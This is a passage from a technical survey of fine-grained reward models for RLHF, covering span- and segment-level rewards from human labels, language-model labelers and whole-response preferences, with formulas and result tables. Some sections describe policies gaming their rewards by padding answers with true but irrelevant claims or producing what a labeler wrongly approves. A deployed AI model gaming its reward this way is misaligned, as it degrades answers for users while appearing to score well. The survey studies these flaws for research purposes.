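All three reward models use Longformer, a language model that processes long inputs but doesn't generate text. Unlike the policy, it uses the words on both sides of each position, so it can score a segment based partly on the text that follows.

The relevance model reads the question and the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. A small classification layer turns the model's output at each separator into a probability that the next sub-sentence has an error. The factuality model works the same way with sentences, and it also reads the passages. Both train on the loss

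$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\phi(g_j \mid x, y)$$

where $g_j$ is the human label of segment $j$ and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the segment counts and 0 if it doesn't. In policy training, the prediction "no error" pays +1 and "has error" pays −1. A doubtful verdict therefore pays as much as a confident one.

The factuality model needs the mask because of the priority rule. If a sentence has a relevance error and no factual error marked, the annotations don't show whether it is true, so $m_j = 0$. Without the mask, the model would learn to treat unchecked statements as correct.

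The mask may introduce a bias. A sentence with a relevance error stays in the training data only if part of it also has a factual error. Every relevance error in that data therefore comes with the label "has error", and the model could learn to treat irrelevance as a sign of falsehood. How much this matters depends on how many sentences have both errors. A new project could avoid the problem by having workers check facts in irrelevant text too, which would take longer.

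Wu and colleagues corrected the relevance data differently, dropping all relevance spans under five words because many of them carried little information or came from very strict workers. This seems inconsistent with the instruction to mark spans as short as possible. They kept short factual spans, which makes sense because a wrong date may be a single word.

The completeness model gives the whole response one score and trains on pairs of responses, with the same kind of loss as an ordinary preference model. A program, rather than workers, compared the responses in these pairs. It matched each part of a worker's corrected answer to the passage sentence with the most similar wording, did the same for four new answers from the starting policy, and then paired the new answers according to how much of the information each one missed. In a manual check of 50 matches, over 90% were right. The matching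 probably works this well because the policy tends to copy from the passages, and it would be less reliable for a policy that paraphrases.

| Reward model | Training data | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 7,379 sub-sentences with an error, 8,059 without | +1 or −1 per sub-sentence |
| Factuality | 1,600 sentences with an error, 3,411 without | +1 or −1 per sentence |
| Completeness | 6,821 pairs of answers | One score per response |
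| Overall preference, for comparison | 14,981 pairs of answers | One score per response |

### How accurate they were

On the development questions, the relevance model matched the human label for 69.6% of sub-sentences and the factuality model for 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, and the overall-preference model 57.2%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the best version of each model was chosen using the same development set.

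The four models had different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. The last two columns below show what a program could score by always giving the same answer. They use the proportions in the training data, so the true values for the development set may differ a little.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | F1 for "has error" (%) | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label (%) | F1 of always guessing "has error" (%) |
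|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 69.6 | 68.5 | 52 | 65 |
| Factuality | 77.8 | 67.5 | 68 | 48 |
| Completeness | 70.9 | – | 50 | – |
| Overall preference | 57.2 | – | 50 | – |

It is unclear which of these two classifiers is better, because the ranking depends on the metric. The relevance model beats guessing by about 18 points in accuracy, compared with about 10 for the factuality model. In F1, the relevance model's gain is only 4 points, while the factuality model's is 19.

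The gap between the completeness model's 70.9% and the preference model's 57.2% is weak evidence that people judge a specific fault more consistently than overall quality, though Wu and colleagues read it as confirmation and the claim may be true. The preference labels came directly from people, who had to weigh several kinds of error against one another. If the development pairs for completeness came from the same matching program as the training pairs, the completeness model only had to learn a fixed rule, which should be easier to predict than human preferences. The preference model had more than twice as many pairs, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its lower score.

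All 20 errors sampled from the relevance model concerned background information, and the model rarely rejected a direct answer to the question. This is expected from the annotation rule, because workers decided whether background was relevant by looking at the reference answer, which the reward model is never given.

The factuality model often made mistakes on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages. It did better on direct answers, which contained over 80% of the factual errors that workers marked. It caught more than 80% of those errors, such as a name taken at random from a passage.

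Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained many versions of the three reward models on QA-Feedback and used each to train T5 policies. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. However, Chen, Zhu and colleagues scored those policies with three more reward models for the same criteria, with exactly the accuracies that Wu and colleagues had reported. These models are wrong in more than a fifth of cases, so they can't very reliably distinguish good policies from ones that scored well by chance, and people didn't rate the answers. The experiment is a reason to test several versions of a reward model, but it is weak evidence for choosing a less accurate one.

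### Human-marked spans since 2023

Longformer classifiers trained on T5's answers are now mainly of historical interest, although they remain a convenient test bed. *Bone Soups* (2025), a method for merging models with different goals, reused the published reward models. Newer projects have many more human annotations and more capable reward models, but they rarely reward the policy segment by segment.

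The main resource is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from tasks in which a model must stick to the documents it receives. It has 17,790 responses from six language models, with 14,289 marked spans of unsupported or contradictory text. Two annotators with relevant degrees, paid $25 an hour, marked each response, and a third review followed when their marks differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. The span agreement looks far better than the poor agreement on span edges in QA-Feedback, but it depends on how much two spans must overlap to count as the same. RAGTruth also separately flags statements that may be true even though the documents don't mention them, so users can apply a looser standard without new annotation. As recently as June 2026, according to *CORTEX*, no other known public dataset for such tasks had human marks fine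 enough to test token-level detection.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a reward model on RAGTruth. The model, based on Qwen3-4B, writes out a verdict on the response and a list of faulty spans. It earns 1 point for a valid format plus, if the verdict is right, the F1 overlap between its spans and the human ones. Compared with training on verdicts alone, training with spans raised F1 for locating errors from 44.4% to 50.4%, but F1 for the verdict only from 77.4% to 78.1%.

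The policy then receives one reward per response, which is 1 if the reward model finds no faulty span and otherwise minus the share of the text that it flags. A clean response can also earn a reward for good writing. An answer with 5% of its text flagged gets −0.05 and one with 20% flagged gets −0.20, a much smaller difference than that between a clean answer and a slightly faulty one. Most of the signal therefore comes from judging whether a response has any faulty span, which span training barely improved. Because every token of a response shares the same advantage, the policy doesn't learn from the reward where the error was.

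Other projects turn detailed marks into preferences between complete texts. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) collected over 8,000 edits that professional writers made to AI-generated prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on the 1,282 pairs of original and edited texts, treating the edited text as preferred. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the disliked spans one at a time and trained the policy directly on the before-and-after pairs, without a reward model. In human comparisons, this policy rated 169 Elo points above one trained on ordinary preferences, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, and the dataset has only 277 responses.

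The usual objection to having people mark spans is the cost. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the early human-labeled work on dense rewards as a proof of concept and argues that such annotation can't scale to the amount of data used in modern training. The timings above suggest that the cost comes less from marking spans than from human labeling in general, since marking spans adds little time when the annotator has to read the answer anyway.

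*The Verification Horizon* (2026) draws its labels from conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant. The engineers have already read the assistant's answer when they reply, so a reply such as "no, revert it" can be treated as a judgement on the preceding work. The paper covers 535,737 exchanges, far more than any of the annotation projects, but 76.6% of the replies, excluding opening requests, were neutral and so provide little information. The labels are also coarse, because each applies to everything the assistant did in response to one request. Although the paper calls the labels human-annotated, a language model assigned them by reading the replies.

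## Getting span labels from a language model

A language model can read and label a response far faster than a human annotator can. The model splits the response into claims or other small units and checks each one. A program then matches each verdict to particular words in the response, so the training algorithm can use the verdicts as rewards.

The labeling can happen before or during policy training. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) has models label a set of responses and then trains reward models on the labels, as Wu and colleagues did with human labels. Four other papers instead run the labeler on every new response the policy writes: *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024), *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues,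 2026).

| Method | Labeler | Unit with a verdict | Algorithm | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELC (Cao and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, or Llama 2 judging its own output | Span | PPO | PPO with only the whole-response reward |
| FGAIF (Jing and Du) | ChatGPT extracts facts, LLaVA 1.5 checks them | Fact, then sub-sentence | PPO | LLaVA-RLHF, trained on human preferences |
| RLFH (Wen and colleagues) | The policy itself | Statement | PPO | The starting model; fine-tuning for factuality |
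| BALTO (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claim, then the wrong tokens in it | A variant of GRPO | GRPO with one faithfulness reward per response |
| FARCA (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-4o extracts facts, a small verifier checks them | Fact | A variant of GRPO | GRPO without factual rewards |

### A critic that marks spans

The simplest approach is to ask a model to highlight text, as an annotator would. Cao and colleagues give a frozen model, the critic, a definition of the property they want, three examples and the policy's response. When the task is to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, for example, the critic should mark "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring" as negative in a sentence about a dull book. Each token in a negative span gets −1 and each token in a positive span gets +1. The algorithm multiplies these values by 0.2 and adds them to the usual reward at the end of the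 response, so four negative tokens lower the total reward by 0.8. The prompt asks for the shortest possible span, which matters because a longer span counts for more even if it expresses the same opinion.

With GPT-2 large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, 59% of continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 43% for ordinary PPO. On the toxicity test used by Wu and colleagues, the average highest toxicity was 0.050, compared with 0.081 for their sentence reward. But GPT-3.5 is much more capable than GPT-2, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge rather than from denser rewards. The experiments with Llama 2 7B as both policy and critic are more informative. With 25 continuations per prompt, the average highest toxicity was 0.176, compared with 0.276 for PPO.

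Placing the same proportion of rewards on random tokens didn't help. Cao and colleagues say the critic helped because it placed rewards accurately, but the random rewards also didn't indicate which responses were toxic, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

Five raters compared summaries for 200 examples and preferred the new policy's to ordinary PPO's on coverage, coherence and factuality. When the main reward was ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, the critic did not significantly improve that score. A critic probably helps only if it measures roughly the same thing as the main reward.

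*Text2Grad* (2025) has a model such as GPT-4o write a critique of a response and then list its positive, neutral and negative spans. Having the model reason about the response before labeling it is a sensible addition, but the labels still depend on one model's overall reading.

### Checking one fact at a time

The labeler has a narrower task when it checks one fact at a time. Jing and Du apply this to LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. ChatGPT extracts three kinds of fact from each sub-sentence: that an object exists, that it has some attribute, and that it stands in some relation to another object. LLaVA 1.5 then compares each fact with the image. If any fact is false, the sub-sentence gets an error label for that kind of fact, so the labeler doesn't have to find the exact wrong word. Three reward models learn to predict the labels, one for each kind, and PPO applies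 their scores at the end of each sub-sentence.

On MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination in answers about images, 36% of the trained model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 68% for LLaVA-RLHF at the same size. Training with a single conventional reward model based on AI labels still gave a rate of 60%. AI labels alone therefore don't explain the improvement, although this comparison changes both the number of criteria and the density of the reward. The gain was much smaller on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, with an F1 of 83.4% compared with 81.5%.

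Wen and colleagues use the policy as its own judge. The policy extracts statements from each sentence of its answer and compares them with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Without the passages, it would tend to approve any statement that matched its memory, even a false one. It labels each statement correct, vague or wrong, with separate labels for hedged statements, and rates the statement's informativeness from 1 to 5.

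### From a verdict to a token reward

The prompts of Wen and colleagues include this sentence, shortened here: "It was possibly founded in 1923 by Arthur K. Watson, a prominent publisher." "It" is *Arthur's Magazine*, which actually ran from 1844 to 1846. The sentence contains three statements, and the one about who founded the magazine isn't contiguous because the date interrupts it.

The method looks for the longest sequence of text that a statement and its sentence share in the same order, allowing gaps. For the statement about the founder, this gives "was … founded … by Arthur K. Watson". The reward goes on the last matching token, so the gap doesn't matter. PPO's value model and advantage estimate then have to assign credit to the earlier words.

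Each statement's truthfulness reward is $f \cdot |g|$, where $f$ depends on the verdict and $g$ on the informativeness rating. The table uses the published values for Qwen2.5-7B, with verdicts and ratings chosen for illustration.

| Statement | Verdict ($f$) | Rating ($g$) | Reward | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The magazine was possibly founded in 1923 | Hedged wrong (−1.5) | 4 (1.0) | −1.50 | 1923 |
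| Arthur K. Watson founded it | Vague (−1.0) | 3 (0.75) | −0.75 | Watson |
| Watson is a prominent publisher | Vague (−1.0) | 2 (0.1) | −0.10 | publisher |

The sentence also earns an informativeness reward:

$$r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\log\Big(1 + \max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum_i g_i\big)\Big)$$

With natural logarithms, this is $1.2 \log(2.85) \approx 1.26$, which brings the sentence's total from −2.35 to −1.09. The formula doesn't use the verdicts, so a false statement can still earn a reward for being informative. This reward is meant to stop the policy from refusing to answer or saying very little.

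The hand-picked values also determine how sure the policy should be before it makes a claim. Suppose a sentence makes one unhedged claim that directly answers the question. With the Qwen values, its reward is about 1.54 if the claim is correct and −1.15 if it is wrong, so a guess has a positive expected reward if it is right more than 43% of the time. With the values for Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is 59%.

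Training raised Llama's average FactScore, the share of an answer's statements that the reference source supports, from 0.639 to 0.686. When Wen and colleagues gave the same feedback only once per sentence, the score was 0.669, and when they gave it once per response, it was 0.647. This is fairly direct evidence for denser rewards, since the source of the labels didn't change. Qwen's scores, in the same order, were 0.668, 0.655 and 0.651. But the trained Qwen model answered only 59% of biography prompts, down from 73%, and this version of FactScore doesn't penalize short answers.

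### Marking only the wrong words

A reward at the end of a statement doesn't show which word made it false. BALTO, the method of Li and colleagues, narrows each false claim to the smallest set of wrong tokens. If a report wrongly gives a fall in revenue as 11.4%, only the tokens of that figure get a penalty, and the rest of the claim gets a reward of zero. If the labeler can't isolate the error, the entire claim gets the penalty.

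BALTO doesn't use a value model, and it sets the advantages directly:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$N^-$ is the number of wrong tokens in the response, and $N^+$ is the number of tokens in supported claims. With 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each wrong token gets an advantage of −1 and each supported token gets +0.1, so the advantages sum to zero. A response with no errors gets no update from this signal.

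Penalizing entire claims instead lowered the share of responses without hallucinations from 92.5% to 82.4% on a set of financial questions. On RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B reached 98.4% with BALTO and 92.0% with GRPO using a reward for the proportion of correct claims. But BALTO also makes answers less informative. Li and colleagues multiply faithfulness by informativeness, which they measure relative to the starting model's answers. On this combined score, BALTO beat every other trained method in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the untrained Qwen3-4B beat BALTO in two of them.

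Xie and colleagues use a program to match facts to words, and it handles several awkward cases. If a name occurs twice in a sentence, a cursor that moves from left to right keeps a later fact from matching the earlier occurrence. If the extractor replaced "he" with a name, the program maps the fact back to "he". A token that belongs to several facts gets the average of their advantages, and the program drops facts it can't locate. It located 98.3% of the facts, but this figure doesn't measure how often it chose the right words.

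When Xie and colleagues spread the advantages over the entire sentence, the average on four hallucination tests fell from 25.4 to 24.4, compared with 23.2 for GRPO without factual rewards. The total gain was therefore small, at 2.2 points, and exact placement accounted for a little under half of it.

Other methods use claims without mapping them back to specific words in the response. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factual scores into one reward for the whole response. This avoids mapping errors but loses the location of the mistake.

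### Paying for true but useless claims

A reward for each supported claim encourages the policy to write more of them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, for every method that gave long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained true claims that didn't address the prompt. FactGRPO, one of the rewards it examined, rose with the number of these claims. It includes a relevance term, but the factuality term outweighs it.

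*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty $\epsilon$ for each claim, giving a total reward of $\sum_k (z_k - \epsilon)$, where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. A claim then has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being correct exceeds $\epsilon$. This discourages wild guesses, but a true but irrelevant claim still receives $1 - \epsilon$. BALTO's balancing is a stronger safeguard against padding. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a fixed +1 for every supported token, informativeness on RAGTruth rose from 71.1% to 89.8%, but the share of responses without hallucinations fell from 98.4% to 72.2%.

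### Labeler errors and shared blind spots

Random labeling errors partly cancel out over many responses, but systematic errors don't, because the policy learns to produce whatever the labeler wrongly approves. The problem can also grow during training. Cao and colleagues keep their critic frozen and warn that the policy's output will become harder for it to evaluate as the policy improves.

The most direct comparison with human judgement comes from Li and colleagues, who had people annotate 90 samples.

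| Stage | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4 | 88.8 |
| Judging that a claim is a hallucination | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6 | 89.8 |

Annotators accepted nearly one in five of the claims that the model labeled as hallucinations. If each recall figure applies to what the previous stage passed on, the whole process finds about 74% of wrong tokens. The location scores look much better than human agreement in earlier annotation projects, but they cover only claims that the model had already correctly identified as hallucinations. A wrong number or date is also easier to locate than a misleading summary.

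Li and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the labels. Missing 20% of the wrong tokens reduced the combined score from 53.6 to 48.7, while marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong reduced it to 33.2. They conclude that false error labels do more damage than missed errors. That may be true, but the two tests changed very different numbers of labels. On average, only 2.8% of the tokens in the starting model's response to these questions were wrong. If half of a response belongs to supported claims, the second test adds false error labels to 10% of its tokens, over three times the number of real errors.

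To detect unreliable verdicts, Xie and colleagues remove the evidence sentence most similar to a fact and run the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, they give the verdict less weight, because it may rest on something other than the evidence. In a pilot study, accuracy against human labels rose with this weighting for three verifiers. But if the policy invents a fact that no source mentions, removing a sentence may not change the score, so a correct verdict against the invention also loses weight. With the published settings, a verdict whose score doesn't change at all gets a weight of about 0.31.

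A labeler that resembles the policy may make the same mistakes. Jing and Du reasonably argue that answering a short question about one fact causes fewer hallucinations than describing a whole image, but their labeler, LLaVA 1.5, is closely related to the policy and may misread the same parts of an image. Wen and colleagues themselves warn that a model judging its own output could validate its own errors.

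Their experiments didn't show such a collapse. A larger Qwen model scored Llama at 0.686 when Llama was its own judge in training and 0.679 when Qwen2.5-7B was the judge. Despite the similar scores, the resulting policies were very different. Llama's biographies contained about 17 correct statements when it judged itself and only 7 when Qwen2.5-7B did. The larger model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.74 to 0.92 for three other systems, which supports its evaluation of complete answers but doesn't validate the statement labels used in training.

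*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that its detector could supply token rewards. People rated the accuracy and completeness of its annotations with help from an advanced language model, so their ratings aren't an independent check either.

### The cost per response

Checking each statement separately takes many model calls. The method of Wen and colleagues uses one call to extract the statements from an answer, then two calls per statement, one to verify it and one to rate it. The starting Qwen model's test answers had about 14 statements each, which means about 29 calls per answer, or 290,000 for one answer to each of the 10,000 training questions. Most of these calls return only a word or a number. A training run still took less than an hour and a half on 16 GPUs, and it needed no separate reward model.

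Xie and colleagues call GPT-4o for every checkable sentence, and their verifier scores most facts twice. They sample six responses per prompt, so even 2,000 factual questions produce 12,000 responses to label. Jing and Du avoid these calls during policy training by using trained reward models, but those models could become less accurate as the policy's responses change.

A labeler can also shorten training enough to offset the computation it uses. In the toxicity task with Llama 2, Cao and colleagues got better results than ordinary PPO with the same total computation, including the labeler's.

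## Learning segment rewards from whole-response preferences

Span labels take work to produce, whether they come from people or language models, and most feedback datasets don't include them. Instead, these datasets record which of two complete responses someone preferred. Yin and colleagues train a segment reward model on such pairs alone. The model scores each segment, a formula combines the scores into one number per response, and training adjusts the segment scores until preferred responses tend to get the higher number.

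### From segment scores to a preference

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with an output layer that produces a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. Before training, the frozen supervised model divides every response into segments by the entropy rule. In a response with $T$ segments, $a_t$ is now a whole segment and $s_t$ is the prompt with all earlier segments. The score of the response is the average of its segment rewards,

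$$e_\phi(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with these averages in place of whole-response scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(e_\phi(x,y^w) - e_\phi(x,y^l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the preferred response has segment rewards of 0.2, 1.6 and 0.6, and the rejected response has 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2. With a difference of 0.6, the model assigns a probability of about 65% to the preferred response being chosen, and the loss for this pair is about 0.44. If each response were a single segment, the method would be the same as ordinary reward model training.

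The pairs come from preference-700K, a public collection of, judging by its name, about 700,000 comparisons. It combines open datasets such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset and HelpSteer. The reward model trains on the collection for one epoch.

A single pair provides little information about individual segments, as the derivative of the loss shows. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the human choice, the loss pushes every segment reward in the preferred response up by $(1-p)/T_w$ and every segment reward in the rejected response down by $(1-p)/T_l$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of segments. In the example, "bristlecone pines" and "I think" would get the same push if they were both segments of the preferred answer. Any difference between their rewards has to come from the other pairs and from how the network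 computes its scores.

### Why an average?

The choice of aggregation function, which combines the segment rewards, implies an assumption about what makes a response good. Using a sum implies that every good segment adds something. Using the maximum implies that one excellent segment can make the whole response good, and using the minimum implies that one bad segment can make it bad. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, and they note that other datasets may need a different function.

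Yin and colleagues base their argument on two printed pairs of answers. In one pair, the question is which trees live longest. The preferred answer names the bristlecone pines of the Sierra Nevada and gives an age of 4,000 years, while the rejected answer talks in general terms about climate, soil and genes. Yin and colleagues conclude that the average quality of the preferred answer is higher. That may be so, but the preferred answer opens with a remark about the lack of scientific consensus, and its advantage comes mostly from two or three short phrases, so the example supports using the maximum segment reward at least as well as the average.

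A better argument comes from an earlier paper on token-level rewards, which shares two authors with theirs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, limit each token reward to between 0 and 1. A sum of such rewards can only grow as a text gets longer, so it favors long texts. They therefore also tried an average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. The soft maximum is

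$$\beta \log \sum_{t} \exp(r_t/\beta)$$

times a scaling factor, where $\beta$ is a temperature (not the strength of the KL penalty). The soft minimum uses $-\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

The second column below gives each function's value for a text of 5 tokens and a text of 15 tokens in which every token has a reward of 1. These values leave out the scaling factor and use $\beta = 2$, the published setting. The other columns give ROUGE-1 scores for a small T5 model on two collections of news summaries.

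| Aggregation function | Scores of the 5-token and 15-token texts | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 and 15 | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Average | 1 and 1 | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft maximum | 4.2 and 6.4 | 39.98 | 32.50 |
| Soft minimum | −2.2 and −4.4 | 40.78 | 33.57 |

The average did best, by a small margin that is larger than the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords can't identify a good summary. Another possible reason is that the soft maximum strongly favors long texts at this temperature. It would give 15 tokens with rewards of 0 a score of 5.4, but 5 tokens with rewards of 1 only 4.2. The soft minimum favors short texts, although Yang and colleagues describe it as unaffected by length. Both effects would be smaller for summaries of the same article, which probably differ less in length than these two texts.

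Yang and colleagues also trained a model to write five-token prompts for a text classifier. Because the prompts all have the same length, the sum and the average are equivalent. They expected the maximum to suit this task because a single keyword can make a prompt work. The maximum scored higher on two of three datasets, by 0.1 and 0.5 points, and lower on the third, by 1.4. All three differences are smaller than the standard deviations.

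This is useful support for the average, but the setting was rather different. An automatic metric ranked the summaries instead of a person, and the learned rewards served as weights in supervised training on reference summaries, without PPO. Yin and colleagues published no comparison of aggregation functions for segments.

Unlike an average over tokens, an average over segments gives every segment equal weight, whatever its length. In the earlier example, "The / bristlecone pine / lives longest", the word "The" gets a third of the weight. The average also discourages additions of middling value, because appending a true but minor point at 0.5 to a response with three segments at 1.0 lowers its score.

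### What the loss cannot determine

Suppose a response has two segments whose rewards should average 1. Rewards of (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (7, −5) all have that average, so they give the same loss. If one response in a pair has four segments and the other has three, there are seven unknown rewards, but the preference label constrains only the difference between the two averages.

Other pairs help because the same network scores them all. If an opening such as "Sure, here is a summary" occurs equally often in preferred and rejected responses, training raises and lowers its reward by roughly equal amounts. The reward for a phrase that occurs mostly in preferred responses will rise. In a simplified case where each phrase has a fixed reward, a preference for A followed by B over A followed by C shows that B has a higher reward than C, but gives no information about A's reward because A appears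 in both responses. To learn A's reward, the model needs pairs in which only one response contains A.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same limit for ordinary reward models. A preference label doesn't show which qualities determined the choice, so the model relies on patterns across similar examples. Those patterns may hold across the dataset but still give the wrong reason for a particular preference. In a segment-level model, this error would appear as a high reward on the wrong phrase.

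The problem is worse in a real model because a segment's reward also depends on the text before it. The model reads from left to right, so it has read the whole response by the time it scores the last segment. It could give that segment $T$ times the quality of the response and give all other segments 0. The average would still be right, so the loss would be as low as for any other division, but the model would in effect be giving a whole-response reward. This extreme is unlikely because training pushes all the segment rewards equally. It is quite plausible, though, that the segments after "bristlecone pines" would get high rewards because the model has already read the correct answer.

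Misplacing rewards among segments would mainly make learning slower and noisier if every possible response still received the same total. That would defeat the purpose of dense rewards, but the same policy would still be best, because PPO optimizes the expected total. However, two reward models that agree on the training pairs may give different totals to the responses that the policy writes later.

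### Do the rewards find the important phrases?

The direct evidence from Yin and colleagues is again a figure that colors the text of two responses by reward. In the response about Buddhism, the segment model gives higher rewards to segments that carry the content, while their token-level model often highlights only some letters of a word, as in "Truths" and "meditation". In the response about earthquakes, the last sentence occurs three times. The segment model gives the repetitions consistently low rewards, while the token-level model still gives some of their tokens high rewards. The repetition is more interesting because a model that ignored context when scoring phrases couldn't have detected it. But the figure covers only two selected examples and shows rewards as shades of color, without numbers.

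When Yang and colleagues trained on reference summaries, they weighted each token by its share of the summary's total reward. These weights depended only on how the reward was distributed within the summary, which the preference loss does not determine. When they used a single learned weight per summary instead, the average of three ROUGE scores fell from 32.63 to 31.69 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.71 to 22.55 on XSum, so the token rewards probably contained information about which words mattered. But the change also affected how much each complete summary counted, so the distribution of reward within summaries may not explain all of the difference. The preferences also came from Meteor, a metric that matches words with a reference summary, and its scores should be easier to trace to individual words than a person's overall judgement.

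A dataset with human-marked spans, such as RAGTruth, would allow a more direct test of whether rewards are assigned to the right segments. One could count how often a segment with a marked error gets a lower reward than the other segments of the same response. Benchmark scores of trained policies can't replace this test, because a policy may improve even if many rewards are assigned to the wrong segments.

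### Averaging in training, summing in PPO

The reward model learns to make averages agree with human preferences. PPO then maximizes the expected sum of the segment rewards, minus the KL penalty. Yin and colleagues adopt the sum because it lets them use standard PPO software, and they don't discuss the mismatch, but it follows directly from their two formulas. With invented numbers:

| | Five segments at 0.6 | Ten segments at 0.4 |
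|---|---|---|
| Average, as in reward training | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sum, as in PPO | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Sum after subtracting 0.5 from every segment | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The reward model predicts that people prefer the shorter response, but PPO would reinforce the longer one. The last row shows that this mismatch depends on the zero point of the rewards, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine. Subtracting 0.5 from every segment reward doesn't change the loss, but PPO would then reinforce the shorter response. For these two responses, subtracting any constant greater than 0.2 puts the sums in the same order as the averages.

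Subtracting $c$ from every reward makes the sum $T(e_\phi - c)$, so extra segments increase the total if their rewards are above $c$ and decrease it if they are below. Yin and colleagues shift the rewards before PPO, as part of a normalization step that depends on a segment's position. This sets a more sensible zero point, but the sum still contains the factor $T$, so it can still rank responses differently from the average. Giving each segment a reward of $r_\phi(s_t,a_t)/T$ would remove the mismatch by making the total equal the average.

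### Sentence rewards from score differences

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, also learn from whole-response preferences, but they use sentences and a different formula. They point out that a model's output at the end of a sentence reflects everything up to that point, and not just the sentence. They therefore define the reward of a sentence as the change in the score. If $v_i$ is the model's output after the prompt and the first $i$ sentences, the reward of sentence $i$ is

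$$\hat r_i = v_i - v_{i-1}$$

One of their examples is advice to a student who is thinking of dropping out. The first two sentences suggest finding out which courses cause trouble and meeting an advisor, and the third complains that school is dull. If the scores were 0.2 after the prompt and then 0.9, 1.4 and 1.1 after the three sentences, the sentence rewards would be 0.7, 0.5 and −0.3. (These numbers are invented, but the paper's colored figure shows the same pattern, with higher rewards for the practical advice than for the complaint.)

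If the differences were simply added up, training would only affect the final score, as in a whole-response model. Their sum is 0.9, the last score minus the prompt's score, because the intermediate scores cancel. The prompt's score also cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues say that training only affects the final score whenever all sentences have equal weights. That is exactly true of a sum, but an average also divides the total by the number of sentences, so the result still depends on the response's length.

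To avoid the collapse, Qiu and colleagues multiply each sentence's reward by a learned weight $w_i$ before adding the rewards. An attention mechanism computes the weights by comparing the text up to each sentence with the complete response, giving more weight to sentences after which the text is closer to the complete response. Policy training also gives each sentence its weighted reward, so the total is the same score that the Bradley-Terry loss was used to train.

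A sentence-level reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, was 2.7 points higher than that of a whole-response model trained on the same data. RewardBench uses only the combined score for each answer, so a model that assigned rewards to the wrong sentences could do just as well.

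Their ablations also tested a variant that averaged the raw scores at the ends of sentences, much as Yin and colleagues average segment rewards. When a special token marked the end of each sentence, this variant did worse than a whole-response model, at 40.1% against 44.0%, which are apparently win rates against the full method. Without the token, plain averaging won 57.6% of direct comparisons with the whole-response model, and the full method won 54.9%. After a correction for length, the full method did better, at 52.2% against 49.8% for plain averaging. These results don't settle whether differences and learned weights are better than a plain average.

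### Exchanging the reward models

Yin and colleagues tested whether the reward model and the policy training must use the same unit by trying both mixed combinations, with Phi3-mini as the policy. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

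| Reward model | Rewards in PPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 18.89 | 1,473 |
| Whole-response | One at the end | 27.05 | 2,164 |
| Whole-response | One per segment | 14.39 | 691 |
| Segment | One at the end (the average) | 27.15 | 2,079 |
| Segment | One per segment | 31.05 | 2,257 |

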